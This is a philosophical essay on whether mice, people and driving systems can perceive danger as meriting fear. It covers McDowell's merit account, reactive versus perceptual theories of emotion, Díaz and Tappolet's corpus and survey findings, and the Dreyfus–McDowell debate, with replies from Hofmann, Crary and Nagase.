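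Learning to sail shows how the same might happen with danger. A beginner is usually terrified when the boat leans over, which in most keelboats is harmless, and pays no attention to the boom, which can swing across and kill her. As she learns, her fear of leaning fades and she becomes wary of the boom, which makes her notice the small shifts of wind that set it moving. On Wiggins's view, she has become a better judge of what is dangerous on the boat, whereas if danger were simply whatever frightens people, she would have changed what was dangerous.

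Merit also helps with an objection from Elijah Millgram. A joke that was very funny at first is no longer funny at the hundredth telling. If evil were related to outrage as the funny is to laughter, Millgram argues, then by the hundredth holocaust, when people had stopped being outraged, it would no longer be evil. McCauley replies that this would follow only if values depended on the reactions that things actually produce. The relevant response is the one they merit, as a person of good character would recognise, and this need not fade. (He adds that moral situations do not repeat themselves as knock-knock jokes do.)

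The reply is even more convincing in the case of fear. A fall from a beam thirty storeys up is just as deadly for a steelworker who no longer feels afraid when walking along it.

### A harmless spider and unfelt radiation

A harmless house spider shows why "causes fear" would be a poor account of danger. Díaz and Tappolet's *Reasons for Fear* mentions innocuous spiders as something that can cause irrational fear. If being dangerous meant being disposed to frighten people, a harmless spider that frightened nearly everyone would be dangerous. On the merit account, it is not dangerous because it does not merit their fear, as the frightened people themselves often say.

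The second case is a radioactive source left in an office drawer. It has no smell and gives off no warmth anyone could feel, so it frightens nobody in the office, but it still merits their fear. A defender of the simpler account could reply that the source would frighten them if they knew about it. But they would also have to know what radiation does to the body, and be neither reckless nor panicky. Patkowski points out that standard conditions are much harder to list for judging values than for judging colours. The obvious way to complete the list is to require that people fear what they ought to, but that requirement already relies on the notion of merit.

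The radioactive source also shows that being dangerous and meriting fear are not quite the same property. Strong radiation can kill a pine forest, and it would be a hazard to the trees even on an island with no animals. But trees cannot be afraid, so the radiation does not merit fear from them. A sheet of paper is a very small hazard because it can cut a finger, but it hardly merits fear. Fear is the fitting response to danger only when the danger is serious enough and the creature can feel fear.

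Danger is always danger to someone, so the fear a situation merits also depends on whose fear it is. When a child steps in front of a car, the driver is not in danger, but the situation merits his fear *for* the child.

### López de Sa's two readings

López de Sa (2006), in *Values vs. secondary qualities*, argues that McDowell, in replying to Mackie, shifts between two interpretations, each of which gives him only half of what he needs. The interpretations differ over who "we" refers to in the claim that a good thing is one we are disposed to desire.

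On the rigid reading, "we" means people as they actually are, even when we are talking about an imaginary world. If a drug in the water supply made everyone indifferent to kindness, kindness would still be good, because people as they actually are value it. This makes value a stable part of reality. But the drugged people would not be motivated by kindness even though it was good, so value and motivation would not be necessarily connected. That necessary connection is what Mackie found strange and what McDowell was supposed to defend.

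On the flexible reading, "we" means people as they would be in the imagined world. This secures the connection between value and motivation, since anything people stopped desiring would stop being good. But value would then change whenever people's desires did, which a realist about values would not want.

McDowell (2006), in *Response to Dan López de Sa*, chooses the rigid reading and says he has no wish to defend the other. He thinks López de Sa has misidentified Mackie's target. In his view, Mackie was attacking the idea that a value would motivate anyone who *recognised* it, and nobody need hold that it would also motivate people who are blind to it. The drugged people have lost the ability to recognise the value of kindness, so their indifference is no counterexample. Similarly, the fact that human eyes are only contingently sensitive to differences in wavelength does not make colours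 unreal. López de Sa (2006) argues in a companion paper that no realist account of value, including a dispositional one, can explain its connection with motivation.

McDowell's reply seems to answer the charge, but the claim that values motivate those who recognise them risks being trivial unless he can say what the ability to recognise values is without mentioning their effect on motivation. For danger, at least, the rigid reading is clearly better. If a drug removed everyone's fear of heights, cliffs would still be as dangerous as before, and more people would probably fall off them.

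McDowell says in the reply that when values produce responses in the way he has in mind, rationality must mediate between the value and the response. This requirement matters more for animals than the dispute over Mackie does. Under it, a hawk could frighten a mouse every day without the mouse ever responding to the fact that the hawk merits fear.

### The merit argument against animals and machines

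McDowell's position suggests the following argument.

1. To perceive something as dangerous is to perceive it as meriting fear.
2. Nobody can perceive something as meriting fear without being able to criticise their own fear, for example by asking whether the thing is really worth being afraid of.
3. Mice cannot criticise their fear, and a driving system presumably has no fear to criticise.
4. Therefore, neither mice nor driving systems perceive anything as dangerous.

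The third premise is plausible for most animals, and fluency in language wouldn't be enough to make a machine an exception. A language model can write a sensible critique of somebody else's fear of spiders, but the premise is about criticising one's own fears.

The case for the second premise is that without some capacity for criticism, there would be no difference for the creature between "this merits fear" and "this frightens me". The philosopher David Velleman, whose view D'Arms discusses, similarly distinguishes merely reacting to something from valuing it. On his view, a reaction becomes a valuing when the subject's conception of what it would make sense to feel regulates the reaction. He calls the result a "guided response", which is still a feeling and not a judgement, but is sensitive to signs of whether it is appropriate.

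This sensitivity might require only that fear grow and shrink with signs of real danger, in which case a mouse that calms down once the hawk is in a cage may have it. Velleman says it requires a conception of what it makes sense to feel, which the mouse presumably lacks. The second premise depends on Velleman's reading, but the point about "merits" and "frightens" does not establish that reading. A mouse whose fear reliably subsided when a threat became harmless would treat frightening things differently depending on whether they could hurt it, without ever considering its fear.

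The first premise is weaker still, because it confuses what makes fear fitting with what a frightened creature has to think. A belief is correct only if it is true, but a small child who believes that it is raining only has to think about the rain, not about whether the proposition "it is raining" deserves to be believed. The standard applies to her belief even if she has no idea of it. Likewise, a hawk may merit a mouse's fear, and a balloon may not, even though the mouse has no thoughts about merit and only has to be aware of the thing it fears.

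Mulligan (1998), in *From Appropriate Emotions to Values*, describes in detail how this could work. Sam sees a large, salivating dog coming towards him quickly with its teeth bared, and he is afraid. There are three possible bases for his fear:

- He may simply see the dog, and see it *as* a large, salivating dog, without forming any belief.
- He may believe that a large, salivating dog is coming towards him.
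- He may believe that a *dangerous* dog is coming towards him.

Many philosophers have claimed that fear always needs the third sort of basis. Mulligan thinks that all three occur and that the first need not involve concepts. Sam's fear is appropriate to the dog's natural features, such as its size, teeth and speed, and he need not first think that the dog is dangerous. On this view, Sam's fear justifies his belief that the dog is dangerous, rather than the other way round.

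The justification can be defeated. If someone sees what looks like rain and then notices a film crew with hoses, the experience no longer justifies the belief that it is raining. Perceptual experience can similarly remove the basis for fear, and seeing small dogs on leads in the distance provides no such basis to begin with. Nothing in this account of the first case requires language, so it could in principle be true of a mouse.

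McDowell would repeat his objection that nonconceptual states cannot supply reasons. Mulligan answers that this confuses Sam's ability to justify himself when challenged with what happened when he became afraid. Sam might say "It looked like a large, salivating dog", but he can move rationally from seeing the dog to being afraid of it without saying so to himself.

The distinction between fitting and thinking defeats the argument as it stands, but it does not explain how fear differs from a reflex such as sneezing. The reflex is for sneezing at things like dust, yet nobody would say that dust merits sneezing. If a mouse's fear can fit or fail to fit the hawk, it must differ from a sneeze in some relevant way. The most promising difference is that fear is about something. Whether fear therefore represents danger depends on what fear is.

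### Fear that persists against judgement

Someone who knows that the spider in the bath is harmless may be afraid of it anyway. D'Arms, like many others, calls such responses recalcitrant. The person seems to be in conflict with herself, and she may well try to get rid of the fear. D'Arms takes this to suggest that the fear itself involves finding the spider dangerous, although she has concluded that it isn't. If the fear were only a racing heart and an urge to leave, it would not conflict with her opinion of the spider.

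If he is right, something can strike a person as dangerous even while she judges that it is not. That weakens the second premise of the merit argument. The arachnophobe can criticise her fear, and does, but the spider still looks dangerous to her whatever she concludes, so her ability to reflect does not seem to be what makes it look that way.

A defender of the argument could reply that she still uses concepts, and that her fear may get its content from concepts she acquired long before she saw this spider. Recalcitrant fear shows that something can seem dangerous to someone who doesn't judge it dangerous, but not that a creature which had never judged anything could be in the same state.

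The comparison with perception is also imperfect. A straight stick looks bent in water, and someone who knows it is straight does not feel irrational when it still looks bent. People often do feel irrational about fears they don't endorse. Fear therefore seems more answerable to reasons than seeing is, which is one motive for the view that fear responds to danger rather than revealing it.

### Does fear reveal danger or respond to it?

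Christine Tappolet and Jesse Prinz have defended perceptual theories of emotion, on which fear itself presents its object as dangerous. A person who sees a tiger leap and feels afraid may become aware of the danger through that fear. On these theories, fear is an imperfect source of knowledge about danger.

Kevin Mulligan, Jean Moritz Müller and Olivier Massin have defended the opposite view, the reactive theory. (Mulligan came to it after the 1998 paper.) Díaz and Tappolet sum it up as the claims that fear of something always depends on a prior, non-emotional representation of it as dangerous, and that the thing's apparent danger is always the motivating reason for the fear. On this theory, someone first grasps that the tiger is dangerous and then fears it for that reason, so a person incapable of fear could know as much about danger as anyone else.

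Reactive theorists disagree about what the prior grasp is. Mulligan thinks it is a feeling of value. Critics reply that such a feeling is either an emotion after all, in which case it cannot come before the emotion, or a mysterious extra kind of state. Müller prefers to treat the prior grasp as a construal of the situation in light of one's concerns, although Robert Roberts, who developed the notion of such construals, thinks they are themselves emotions. Massin allows many kinds of prior grasp, including beliefs, memories, imaginings and nonconceptual perceptions of value.

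Müller (2019), in *Response-Dependent Normative Properties and the Epistemic Account of Emotion*, gives the strongest argument against combining McDowell's idea of merit with a perceptual theory. He calls the property of meriting fear "fearsomeness", and argues that if it really calls for fear, it must be able to guide people, so they must in general be able to become afraid of fearsome things *because* the things are fearsome. But if people normally find out that a thing is fearsome by being afraid of it, they are already afraid before its fearsomeness can guide them. Müller compares this to a cardboard box with "Please tear open" printed on the inside of the flap, where people can read it only after they have torn the box open.

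Müller considers two replies. The first is that people sometimes learn from others that a thing is fearsome and only then come to fear it. Müller grants this, but says that such cases are exceptions on a perceptual theory, whereas fearsomeness should be able to guide fear as a rule. The second is that fearsomeness might give people who are already afraid a reason to stay afraid. Müller answers that what is fearsome simply calls for fear, not for staying afraid if one already is.

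Müller assumes the requirement of guidance without arguing for it, and the requirement may be too strong. Mulligan's early paper suggests another reply. The dog's teeth and speed make it dangerous, and they can guide Sam's fear. His fear then responds to the right features even though he does not grasp the dog's fearsomeness beforehand. Müller would say that Sam's fear is guided by the dog's teeth and not by its fearsomeness. That is true, but it is hard to see what his fear lacks as a result.

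Müller has also argued that emotions *feel* like responses in which we take a stance towards something. Díaz and Tappolet think this makes fear too active, since people usually find themselves afraid without having taken a stance. They add that fear could be a response and still be what first makes someone aware of danger. Jonathan Mitchell holds a similar view, that the emotional response is itself the evaluation and does not follow an earlier one.

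### How people explain their fears

Much of the case for the reactive theory is based on how people talk. Müller and Mulligan say that we commonly explain fear by citing danger, as when we say that Peter is afraid of losing his job because losing it would be a threat to him. Díaz and Tappolet checked this in the Corpus of Contemporary American English, which contains more than a billion words of speech, fiction, journalism and other text from 1990 to 2019.

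Díaz and Tappolet found 175 instances of the phrase "afraid because". In only 3 of them (1.7 per cent), the next nine words included "danger", "threat", "risk", "harm" or a related word such as "risky". They then searched for sentences in which someone is "afraid of" a thing "because" of something else. Of the 630 they found, 12 (1.9 per cent) then mentioned danger or one of the related terms. This count favours the reactive theory, because it includes 5 sentences that they considered arguably irrelevant, such as one saying that it is irrational to fear tarantulas because they aren't dangerous. More typical explanations were that a man was roaring, or that fire can kill you.

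Reactive theorists reply that these explanations make sense only because everyone assumes that the features mentioned are dangerous. As evidence, Massin points out that it is odd to say that one is afraid of a dog because of its big sharp teeth, but that the teeth don't make it at all dangerous. Díaz and Tappolet explain the oddity differently. It may be hard to understand someone who, like the arachnophobe, fears a thing while regarding it as *not dangerous*. But this is different from fearing a thing without regarding it as dangerous, as someone who hasn't considered whether it is dangerous might do.

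To test the reply more directly, Díaz and Tappolet surveyed 51 people recruited online. Each participant rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with two of three statements: that there are reasons to be afraid of an animal with big sharp teeth that is approaching rapidly, of unhygienic street food that can cause food poisoning, and of a cliff edge that is high and slippery. After each rating, participants explained their answer. Díaz and Tappolet predicted that if people accept such reasons only because they assume danger, those who agreed should mention danger in their explanations.

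| Statement | Ratings above 4 | Explanations among these that used a word for danger, threat, risk or harm |
|---|---|---|
| Animal | 31 of 33 | 8 |
| Street food | 28 of 37 | 5 |
| Cliff edge | 28 of 32 | 12 |
| All | 87 of 102 | 25 |

Most of the explanations used words like "attack", "sick" and "fall" instead. Díaz and Tappolet conclude that there are non-evaluative reasons for fear, and that a person can be afraid for such a reason without first thinking of the thing as dangerous.

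The results are good evidence against the claim that people usually explain fear by naming danger, but weaker evidence about what people grasp when they are afraid. Someone who says that fire can kill you has said what the danger is without using the word "dangerous". Díaz and Tappolet object that if any mention of attack or illness counts as evaluative, no linguistic evidence could refute the reactive theory. That may be so, but it could equally mean that word counts are the wrong way to test the theory.

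The design has other limits. The searches covered only a few words for danger and would have missed "deadly" and "unsafe". The survey was small, and its questions were about normative reasons to be afraid, whereas the reactive theory is about motivating reasons. Díaz and Tappolet acknowledge this difference and reply that reactive theorists take the two kinds of reason to be closely connected. People may also have left danger out because it seemed too obvious to mention. More than a quarter of the explanations did mention danger or something like it, which is evidence against this possibility but does not rule it out.

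How English speakers talk about fear is at best indirect evidence about mice, but it does undermine one argument that a mouse's fear is defective. Frightened people certainly have a concept of danger, yet they mostly explain their fear by citing teeth, height and speed. So a mouse's fear is not necessarily defective just because features of the hawk triggered it without any prior thought about danger.

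### Creatures without concepts and systems without feelings

Perceptual theories give the stronger case that a mouse can represent danger. If fear presents its object as dangerous, and can do so without concepts, then a frightened mouse represents danger just by being frightened. But it is hard to show that the mouse is frightened. Running and freezing are not enough to show it, and the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux has argued that the brain circuits that control such defences are not the source of conscious fear.

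The same theories are less helpful for a driving system that feels nothing, because it lacks what they regard as an important way of becoming aware of danger. Díaz and Tappolet accept, however, that people sometimes represent danger without emotion, as when someone believes on good evidence that a tiger is dangerous and becomes afraid as a result. A system without fear might resemble a colour-blind person with a reliable instrument for measuring light, who can tell which cherries are red but has never seen them look red. It could pick out what is liable to cause harm, but it is more doubtful that it could also understand what it is for something to be worth fearing.

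On the reactive theory, a driving system doesn't need feelings to grasp danger, because the grasp comes before the emotional reaction and is not itself emotional. A system that met the conditions for representing danger would lack only the reaction. A person who brakes calmly for a child, with no time to be afraid, seems to be in much the same position.

The reactive theory is harder for the mouse to satisfy, because the mouse must represent the hawk as dangerous before it can be afraid of it. If that representation has to be an evaluative belief, and belief requires concepts, then mice without concepts are never afraid, which is difficult to accept. Massin's version avoids this result by letting a nonconceptual perception of danger take the place of the belief. But on every version, the apparent danger is the mouse's motivating reason for its fear, so a reactive theorist who accepts that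 the mouse is afraid must also accept that it can respond to a reason.

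## Responding to a reason and recognising it as a reason

A skater who sees that the ice ahead is thin may simply turn back. Or she may ask whether thin ice is reason enough to turn back when a child has fallen in further out. John McDowell accepts that animals respond to dangers that are reasons for them to flee, but he thinks only humans can ask whether a danger is reason enough.

### McDowell's fleeing animal

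In *Conceptual Capacities in Perception* (2006), McDowell defends the traditional idea that reason sets humans apart from other animals. He takes rationality to be responsiveness to reasons *as such*, and points out that this wording allows for animals to respond to reasons in some other way. His example is an animal fleeing from danger. Danger is a reason to flee, so the animal is responding to something that really is a reason for what it does. *Agent and Person*, a thesis chapter on McDowell's view of action, illustrates the point with a dog and adds that we can describe the dog this way without attributing to it the belief that it is in danger.

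A human being who feels the same urge can "step back" from it and ask whether the apparent danger is, here and now, a sufficient reason for fleeing. Suppose a young bull trots towards a hiker and her dog. The hiker may want to run as badly as the dog does, but she can ask herself whether the bull is only curious and whether running would provoke it. Whether she then walks to the gate or runs, she has decided for herself, which is why McDowell speaks of "self-determining" subjectivity. The dog may stay too, perhaps because it is more attached to her than afraid of the bull, but on McDowell's view it has not considered whether the bull gives it a reason to run.

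McDowell thinks people can act for a reason without stepping back. "It is enough that one could," he writes. In another example from the same paper, a walker turns right at a crossing of paths because a signpost points that way. She need not have told herself that the signpost gave her a reason. If someone later asks why she turned right, she can mention the signpost, and her answer may be all that shows she was responding rationally to it rather than turning at random.

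"Could" has two meanings here. A driver who brakes the instant a child steps out has no time to step back and ask herself whether to brake, so in one sense she could not have done so. She still has the general ability, just as a pianist can still play the piano when there isn't one in the room. McDowell presumably means the general ability, since otherwise people's most urgent responses to danger would not be responses to reasons as such. But then the difference between her braking and an animal's leap aside lies in something she can do at other times, and it is not obvious why that should matter to what she did this time.

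### The lioness and her cubs

McDowell (1979) had earlier drawn a sharper line between people and animals in *Virtue and Reason*, where he contrasts a kind person with a lioness defending her cubs. He says the lioness's behaviour is called courageous "only by courtesy", because he takes it to come from blind habit or instinct. A kind person behaves just as reliably, but on each occasion the person is aware that the situation requires a certain sort of behaviour, and behaves that way for that reason.

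McDowell thinks a kind person does not need the concept of kindness, as long as he sees what he does as "the thing to do". So the lioness does not need a vocabulary of virtues to recognise danger as a reason. She only has to be aware, in some way, that the threat to her cubs calls for her to stay. It is hard to tell from her behaviour whether she is, since she would stay and fight either way.

McDowell's account of courage complicates the comparison. He argues that a courageous person's reason for standing firm *silences* the risk to his life rather than outweighing it, so that in this situation he does not see the danger as any reason to leave. Someone who has to overcome an inclination to leave shows only what Aristotle called continence, which falls short of virtue. On this account, the ability to recognise danger as a reason includes recognising when it isn't one. It also means that the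 lioness's lack of hesitation is not evidence that she lacks this ability, because a fully courageous human would not hesitate either.

McDowell's later remarks about animals are less dismissive. In 2006 he allowed that a fleeing animal at least responds to a reason. Nagase (2026), in *The Intimate Harmony Between the Intellect and Sensibility*, quotes a 2018 essay in which McDowell says that only language users occupy the space of reasons "in the primary sense". (The "space of reasons" is Wilfrid Sellars's phrase for the domain of justifying and being able to justify what one says.) But McDowell also allows that there is a "kinship" between explaining what people do for reasons and explaining the purposive behaviour of animals. Crary (2012), in *Dogs and Concepts*, notes that McDowell wrote in *Mind and World* as if all the natural sciences explained things by laws, but later sympathised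 with the view that biological explanations in terms of purposes are intelligible in their own way.

### What McDowell argues and what he stipulates

McDowell's case for excluding animals has six steps.

1. To respond to a reason as such is to respond to it while able to step back and ask whether it is a good enough reason. (*Definition*)
2. Only a creature with a language can step back in this way. (*Substantive claim*)
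3. No animals other than human beings have a language of the required kind. (*Substantive claim*)
4. Therefore, no other animals respond to reasons as such. (*Follows from 1, 2 and 3*)
5. Conceptual capacities are those that belong to a being's responsiveness to reasons as such. (*Stipulation*)
6. Therefore, no other animals have conceptual capacities. (*Follows from 4 and 5*)

McDowell stipulates the link between concepts and reasons rather than arguing for it, so his conclusion that animals lack conceptual capacities means only that they cannot step back. A mouse could lack concepts in this sense and still tell a hawk from a pigeon, because McDowell does not count an ability to discriminate as conceptual.

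McDowell's claim that the ability to step back is "coeval with command of a language" is plausible up to a point, but it could be false. To ask whether a danger is a sufficient reason to flee, a creature has to think about the danger, the fleeing and the relation between them while resisting the urge to run. Sentences are a good way to do this, but they may not be the only way. If an animal without language checked whether its grounds for doing something were any good, and changed course when they weren't, it would have at least part of the ability that McDowell reserves for speakers. Researchers have looked for such behaviour in apes. An experiment could therefore overturn McDowell's reason for thinking that his stipulation excludes animals.

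Even if all six steps are right, a mouse may still represent a hawk as dangerous, and the danger may still be a reason for the mouse to run. McDowell's more ambitious claim is about human beings. Since he denies that nonconceptual states can supply reasons for belief, he concludes that our experience itself draws on our conceptual capacities. Similarly, he thinks that even what people do without thinking involves reason.

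### Dreyfus on absorbed skill

Hubert Dreyfus, who drew on Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, thought this could not be true of skilled action. *Overcoming the myth of the mental* (Dreyfus, 2006) compares knowledge to a building. The upper floors are conceptual thought, and the ground floor is the bodily skills for coping with the world that we share with animals and infants. Dreyfus accuses McDowell of describing the upper floors without the ground floor that supports them.

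Dreyfus's favourite example was Chuck Knoblauch, a second baseman for the New York Yankees who had been the best infielder of his year. Knoblauch began to think about the mechanics of his throwing, and from then on he often threw wildly to first base. Yet he still fielded brilliantly when a hard-hit ball left him no time to think. In *The return of the myth of the mental* (2007), Dreyfus concludes that people who monitor what they are doing become competent at best. He argues that McDowell cannot explain this, because on McDowell's view the same sort of conceptual content is present whether or not people are paying attention.

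Dreyfus (2007), in *Response to McDowell*, goes further by denying that fully absorbed action has a subject. He quotes Jean-Paul Sartre's remark that when he runs after a streetcar "there is no I", and recalls a chess grandmaster who said that under extreme time pressure his arm sometimes made a move before he had taken in the position. Dreyfus explains such cases by *solicitations*, which, unlike Gibson's affordances, depend on what someone is doing at the time. A door solicits only someone on the way out, whose hand begins to take the shape of the doorknob. The movement is not a mere reflex, because it is directed at something and can succeed or fail, but Dreyfus does not think the person makes it for a reason.

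Much of what people do about danger seems to fit this description. A cyclist deep in conversation steers around a pothole and may not remember it a minute later. If Dreyfus is right, the pothole repelled her, and she did not take it as a reason for anything.

#### McDowell's replies

McDowell never equated rationality with watching oneself act. Knoblauch examined his movements as he made them, whereas the walker at the signpost gives her reason afterwards. As *Agent and Person* points out, Knoblauch's collapse is therefore irrelevant to whether skilled people act for reasons. Dreyfus came to accept part of McDowell's explanation, that Knoblauch had tried to turn the component movements of a throw into actions in their own right. He still thought that even noticing that things are going well can break a person's flow. The chess example is also open to dispute. Montero (2011), in *Intuitions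 without concepts lose the game*, argues that even the intuitive side of expert chess is "rational through and through".

Dreyfus's better objection is that McDowell makes a category mistake when he says that conceptual capacities are "operative" in people even when they are not deliberately exercising them. Dreyfus argues that people exercise capacities on particular occasions, and that having a capacity does not mean it is always at work. *Agent and Person* answers that a capacity can become active without its owner's deciding to use it. For example, a literate driver who looks at a stop sign cannot help reading the word. This makes McDowell's idea coherent, but it does not show that conceptual capacities are active in *everything* that skilled people do. The cyclist could probably say why she swerved, if someone asked her at once, but she could hardly say why her hands turned the handlebars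 at exactly that speed. McDowell may not need her to, since he allows that a skilled person catching a frisbee has a concept of catching it without having one for each movement involved.

Dreyfus argues that because we share our basic perceptual and coping skills with other animals, and other animals are not rational, these skills cannot be permeated with rationality in us. McDowell, in *What Myth?* (2007), calls this the "quick argument" and rejects it. He replies that sharing these skills means only that some descriptions are true both of us and of other animals. A person and a cat may both go through a hole in a wall because it is big enough, but there may be more to say about the person. Similarly, a toddler and a chess player may both push a pawn forward two squares, but only the chess player is opening a game.

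McDowell's reply shows that the quick argument is invalid, but not that the person's reason was at work. For that, he has to rely on his general argument about experience and belief. Bergamin (2016), in a thesis on the debate, takes a view between the two. He agrees with Dreyfus that people share a kind of experience with other animals, and that this experience needs a sort of translation before people can think about it in concepts. But he thinks Dreyfus underestimates how much the two kinds of content depend on each other in humans.

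#### What the exchange settles about animals

The exchange between Dreyfus and McDowell settles very little about animals, because they hardly disagree about them. Dreyfus uses the claim that animals are not rational as a premise, and McDowell accepts it. If Dreyfus is right, some of people's quickest escapes from danger are of the same kind as a mouse's. This would imply that the person has no reason for running, rather than that the mouse has one, because Dreyfus argues in *Detachment, Involvement, and Rationality* (2007) that people have no reasons for many of the things they do. If McDowell is right, a person's escape may differ from a mouse's even when the two look exactly alike, which leaves open what the mouse's escape involves.

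In McDowell's signpost example, the walker acts for a reason without deliberating. The example therefore counts against the argument, which people sometimes make, that an animal cannot be acting for a reason because it reacts without deliberating. If the mouse does not act for a reason, some other difference between it and the walker must explain why.

### Hofmann's case against required reflection

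Frank Hofmann objects to McDowell from nearly the opposite direction. Where Dreyfus thinks that people often act without reasons, Hofmann thinks that they often respond to reasons that they are not even able to recognise as reasons. Hofmann (2024), in *Rationality and Reflection*, attributes three theses to McDowell:

- Properly responding to normative reasons requires self-conscious reflection.
- The reflection it requires is reflection on one's own reasons.
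- Taken together, properly responding to normative reasons requires self-conscious reflection on one's own reasons.

McDowell requires only the ability to reflect, and Hofmann asks what that ability could contribute when it is not used. A bridge's safety depends partly on its ability to carry a heavy load, even if no heavy lorry ever crosses it. But whether a football team won depends on the goals it scored, not on its ability to score. Hofmann finds no explanation in McDowell of why responding to a reason should be more like being safe than like winning.

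McDowell could answer that the ability to recognise a reason as a reason affects what a person would do if her information changed. A hiker running from a bull would stop if she realised that a new medicine was making her panic at everything. To use this information, she has to think about whether to trust her fear. But a mouse's behaviour also changes with what it learns about a threat, so the answer works only for information that a creature cannot use without reflecting. It also does not explain why someone who will never receive such information needs the ability in order to respond to the bull.

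Hofmann's three theses fit McDowell's view only if "properly responding" means responding to a reason as a reason. McDowell's fleeing animal responds to a reason without being able to reflect on it, and Hofmann also thinks this is possible. Hofmann would call such a response rational and McDowell would not. Much of their disagreement about animals may therefore be about what to call rational, but they disagree more deeply about people.

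#### The argument from entanglement

Hofmann's main argument aims to show that McDowell's requirement is too demanding even for adult human beings.

1. A woman sees a grey object and comes to believe that it is grey. Her visual system produced the experience through a series of unconscious inferences that she cannot inspect.
2. On another day, a blue object looks grey to her, and she forms the same belief in the same way. This time she does not gain knowledge. The success of the conscious step from experience to belief therefore depends on the success of the unconscious steps before it, which is what Hofmann means by entanglement.
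3. On McDowell's view, her reason on the first day is that she is genuinely perceiving the object to be grey. An illusion would not give her the same reason.
4. To recognise this reason as a reason, she must be able to know that she is perceiving and not suffering an illusion.
5. Introspection cannot tell her this, because it reveals only how things look to her.
6. If she relied on somebody else's word, perception would no longer be an independent source of knowledge. If she relied on knowing that the light is good, she would have to have learned that by perception too, and the same problem would arise again.
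7. She therefore cannot recognise her reason as a reason, even on the first day. If she had to be able to, she could not know by looking that the object is grey. But obviously she can know this, so the requirement must be wrong.

Hofmann considers whether the woman's reason could be the fact she perceives, that the object is grey, rather than her perceiving it. She would then no longer need to know that she is free from illusion, and anyone can see that an object's being grey is an excellent reason to believe that it is grey. Hofmann replies that she would then know only that *if* the object is grey, that is a reason to believe it. To recognise the fact as a reason, she must know that the object *is* grey. According to McDowell, this knowledge requires a reason, and the only one available is the fact itself. But she cannot use the fact as a reason until she knows it, so the proposal is circular.

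#### How strong the argument is

Hofmann's inference from the day of the illusion to the day of the genuine perception is doubtful. The fact that a dreamer cannot tell that she is dreaming does not show that someone awake cannot know that she is awake. Hofmann himself quotes McDowell's view that perception is a capacity to get into positions in which one knows that one knows *through* perception. On this view, when the woman's sight works properly, it enables her to know both what colour the object is and that she is seeing it. Hofmann could fairly ask how sight enables her to know that she is seeing, but his argument assumes that it doesn't.

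The argument also demands knowledge where McDowell's 2006 paper asks for less. There he requires a capacity to assess whether "putative reasons" warrant an action or belief. A walker can ask whether to trust a signpost even if a prankster has turned it round and she has no means of finding out. The ability to raise the question therefore survives Hofmann's argument, even if the ability to reach a correct answer does not. (McDowell's later claims about perceptual knowledge are stronger, and there Hofmann's reading is fair.)

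The circle in Hofmann's reply to the escape arises because the woman's reason has the same content as the belief it supports. But the hiker's reason is that the bull is charging, and her response is to run, so she can know that the bull is charging and recognise this as a reason to run without circularity. Hofmann would ask how she knows that the bull is charging. Timothy Williamson, whose view Hofmann discusses, would answer that perceptual knowledge does not need to rest on a reason. McDowell cannot give this answer, because he thinks that perception supplies reasons for belief, but someone else could accept it and still hold that acting on a reason requires reflection.

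The argument from entanglement is therefore a weak objection to McDowell's account of fleeing. Hofmann's simpler question about the unused ability is a stronger one, because it applies to action as much as to belief.

#### Two layers of rationality

Hofmann proposes that people respond to reasons in two ways. In the basic way, someone is aware of a fact that is a reason and has a learned competence to respond to such facts in the way they call for. For example, she sees rain and takes an umbrella. Her response fits the reason because it comes from this competence, not by accident, but she need not be able to recognise the rain *as* a reason. In the reflective way, she also knows that the rain is a reason to take an umbrella, which puts her in a position to know that her response is justified. Hofmann regards this knowledge as a further achievement that many rational responses lack.

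This would allow small children and other animals to be rational, in principle. Hofmann has also argued that genuinely perceiving a fact is enough to possess it as a reason, even if the perception is nonconceptual. A mouse that sees a hawk diving might then have a reason to run without having the concept of a hawk, a dive or a reason.

Hofmann's account must exclude the smoke alarm, which also responds reliably to a fact that counts in favour of leaving the building. He can exclude it on two grounds, because an alarm is not aware of the smoke and because his account covers only beliefs, desires, intentions and the actions that come from them. But the second condition also applies to mice. If a mouse runs from a hawk without anything like an intention, its running is not a rational response on Hofmann's account either, however well it fits the danger.

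### Changing McDowell's view from within

Alice Crary and Daniel Nagase are both more sympathetic to McDowell than Hofmann is, but they think McDowell's approach allows for animals with concepts.

#### Crary's dogs

Crary thinks that critics misread McDowell when they accuse him of treating animals as mindless brutes, and that their mistake is hard to explain while using "concept" only in his technical sense. She therefore introduces a more flexible notion of a concept, which can apply to animals that cannot step back and ask whether they have reasons. This changes McDowell's stipulation about the word but not his claim about stepping back, so a dog might have concepts in her sense and still be unable to respond to a reason as such.

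Part of Crary's case is a reply to Donald Davidson, who observed that whether someone believes something depends on how we describe it. Crary's young daughter may believe that she has handed her mother a piece of mail without believing that she has handed her a tax letter, even if it is one. Davidson argued that descriptions of animals' beliefs do not work like this. Crary replies that her dog may believe that they are walking down a street without believing that the street is named after an American president. Fear can be selective in the same way. If a dog cowers from the vet at the surgery but greets the same man happily in the park, it does not fear him under every description.

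This is a good reply to Davidson, but it does not establish much. Even a salamander's state might represent a snake as a predator without representing it as a garter snake, so all representations may be sensitive to one description and not another. Crary also uses stories by people who lived with dogs, which suggest more but are harder to interpret. In Crary's telling, George Pitcher's housetrained dog Remus objected to a strange dog's stay in the house by walking up to Pitcher's chair and urinating on the rug. But dogs often mark places where an unfamiliar dog has been, so it would help to know whether Remus did the same when Pitcher was out.

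Crary suggests more broadly that dogs occupy "partial stages of rational development", with partial forms of freedom. She contrasts her view with that of Richard Rorty, who held that children acquire concepts, reasons and knowledge all at once, at about four, and have no more primitive form of them before that. If children instead acquire reason gradually, some animals could have the earlier parts of it without the later ones. Crary thinks that a dog that shares a household's routines may become trustworthy and not merely predictable. Guide dogs seem a promising case because trainers teach them to refuse an order to cross when a car is coming. A good guide dog therefore disobeys its owner in response to a danger that threatens them both. As far as anyone knows, it does this without asking itself whether the car is a good enough reason to disobey.

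#### Nagase's degrees of conceptual control

Nagase holds that reflection takes place when a creature acquires and maintains an ability, not each time it uses the ability. An expert radiologist can spot a lesion on an X-ray in under 200 milliseconds, which is too short for a voluntary eye movement, let alone for reflection. But she learned to see lesions partly by understanding why fluid in the lungs blocks X-rays differently from air, and then training herself to notice the marks that fluid leaves. Nagase says that the concept of lung disease controls her perception because the concept guided how she improved that perception.

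The same could be true of the driver who brakes at once for a child. If she learned to look for feet beneath parked vans because she understood what vans can hide, her reflection has already shaped how she sees the street. This seems a better answer to Dreyfus than saying that her conceptual capacities are always "operative". It also gives Hofmann an example of how an ability can matter even when someone is not using it, since the driver's earlier use of it helps explain what she does now.

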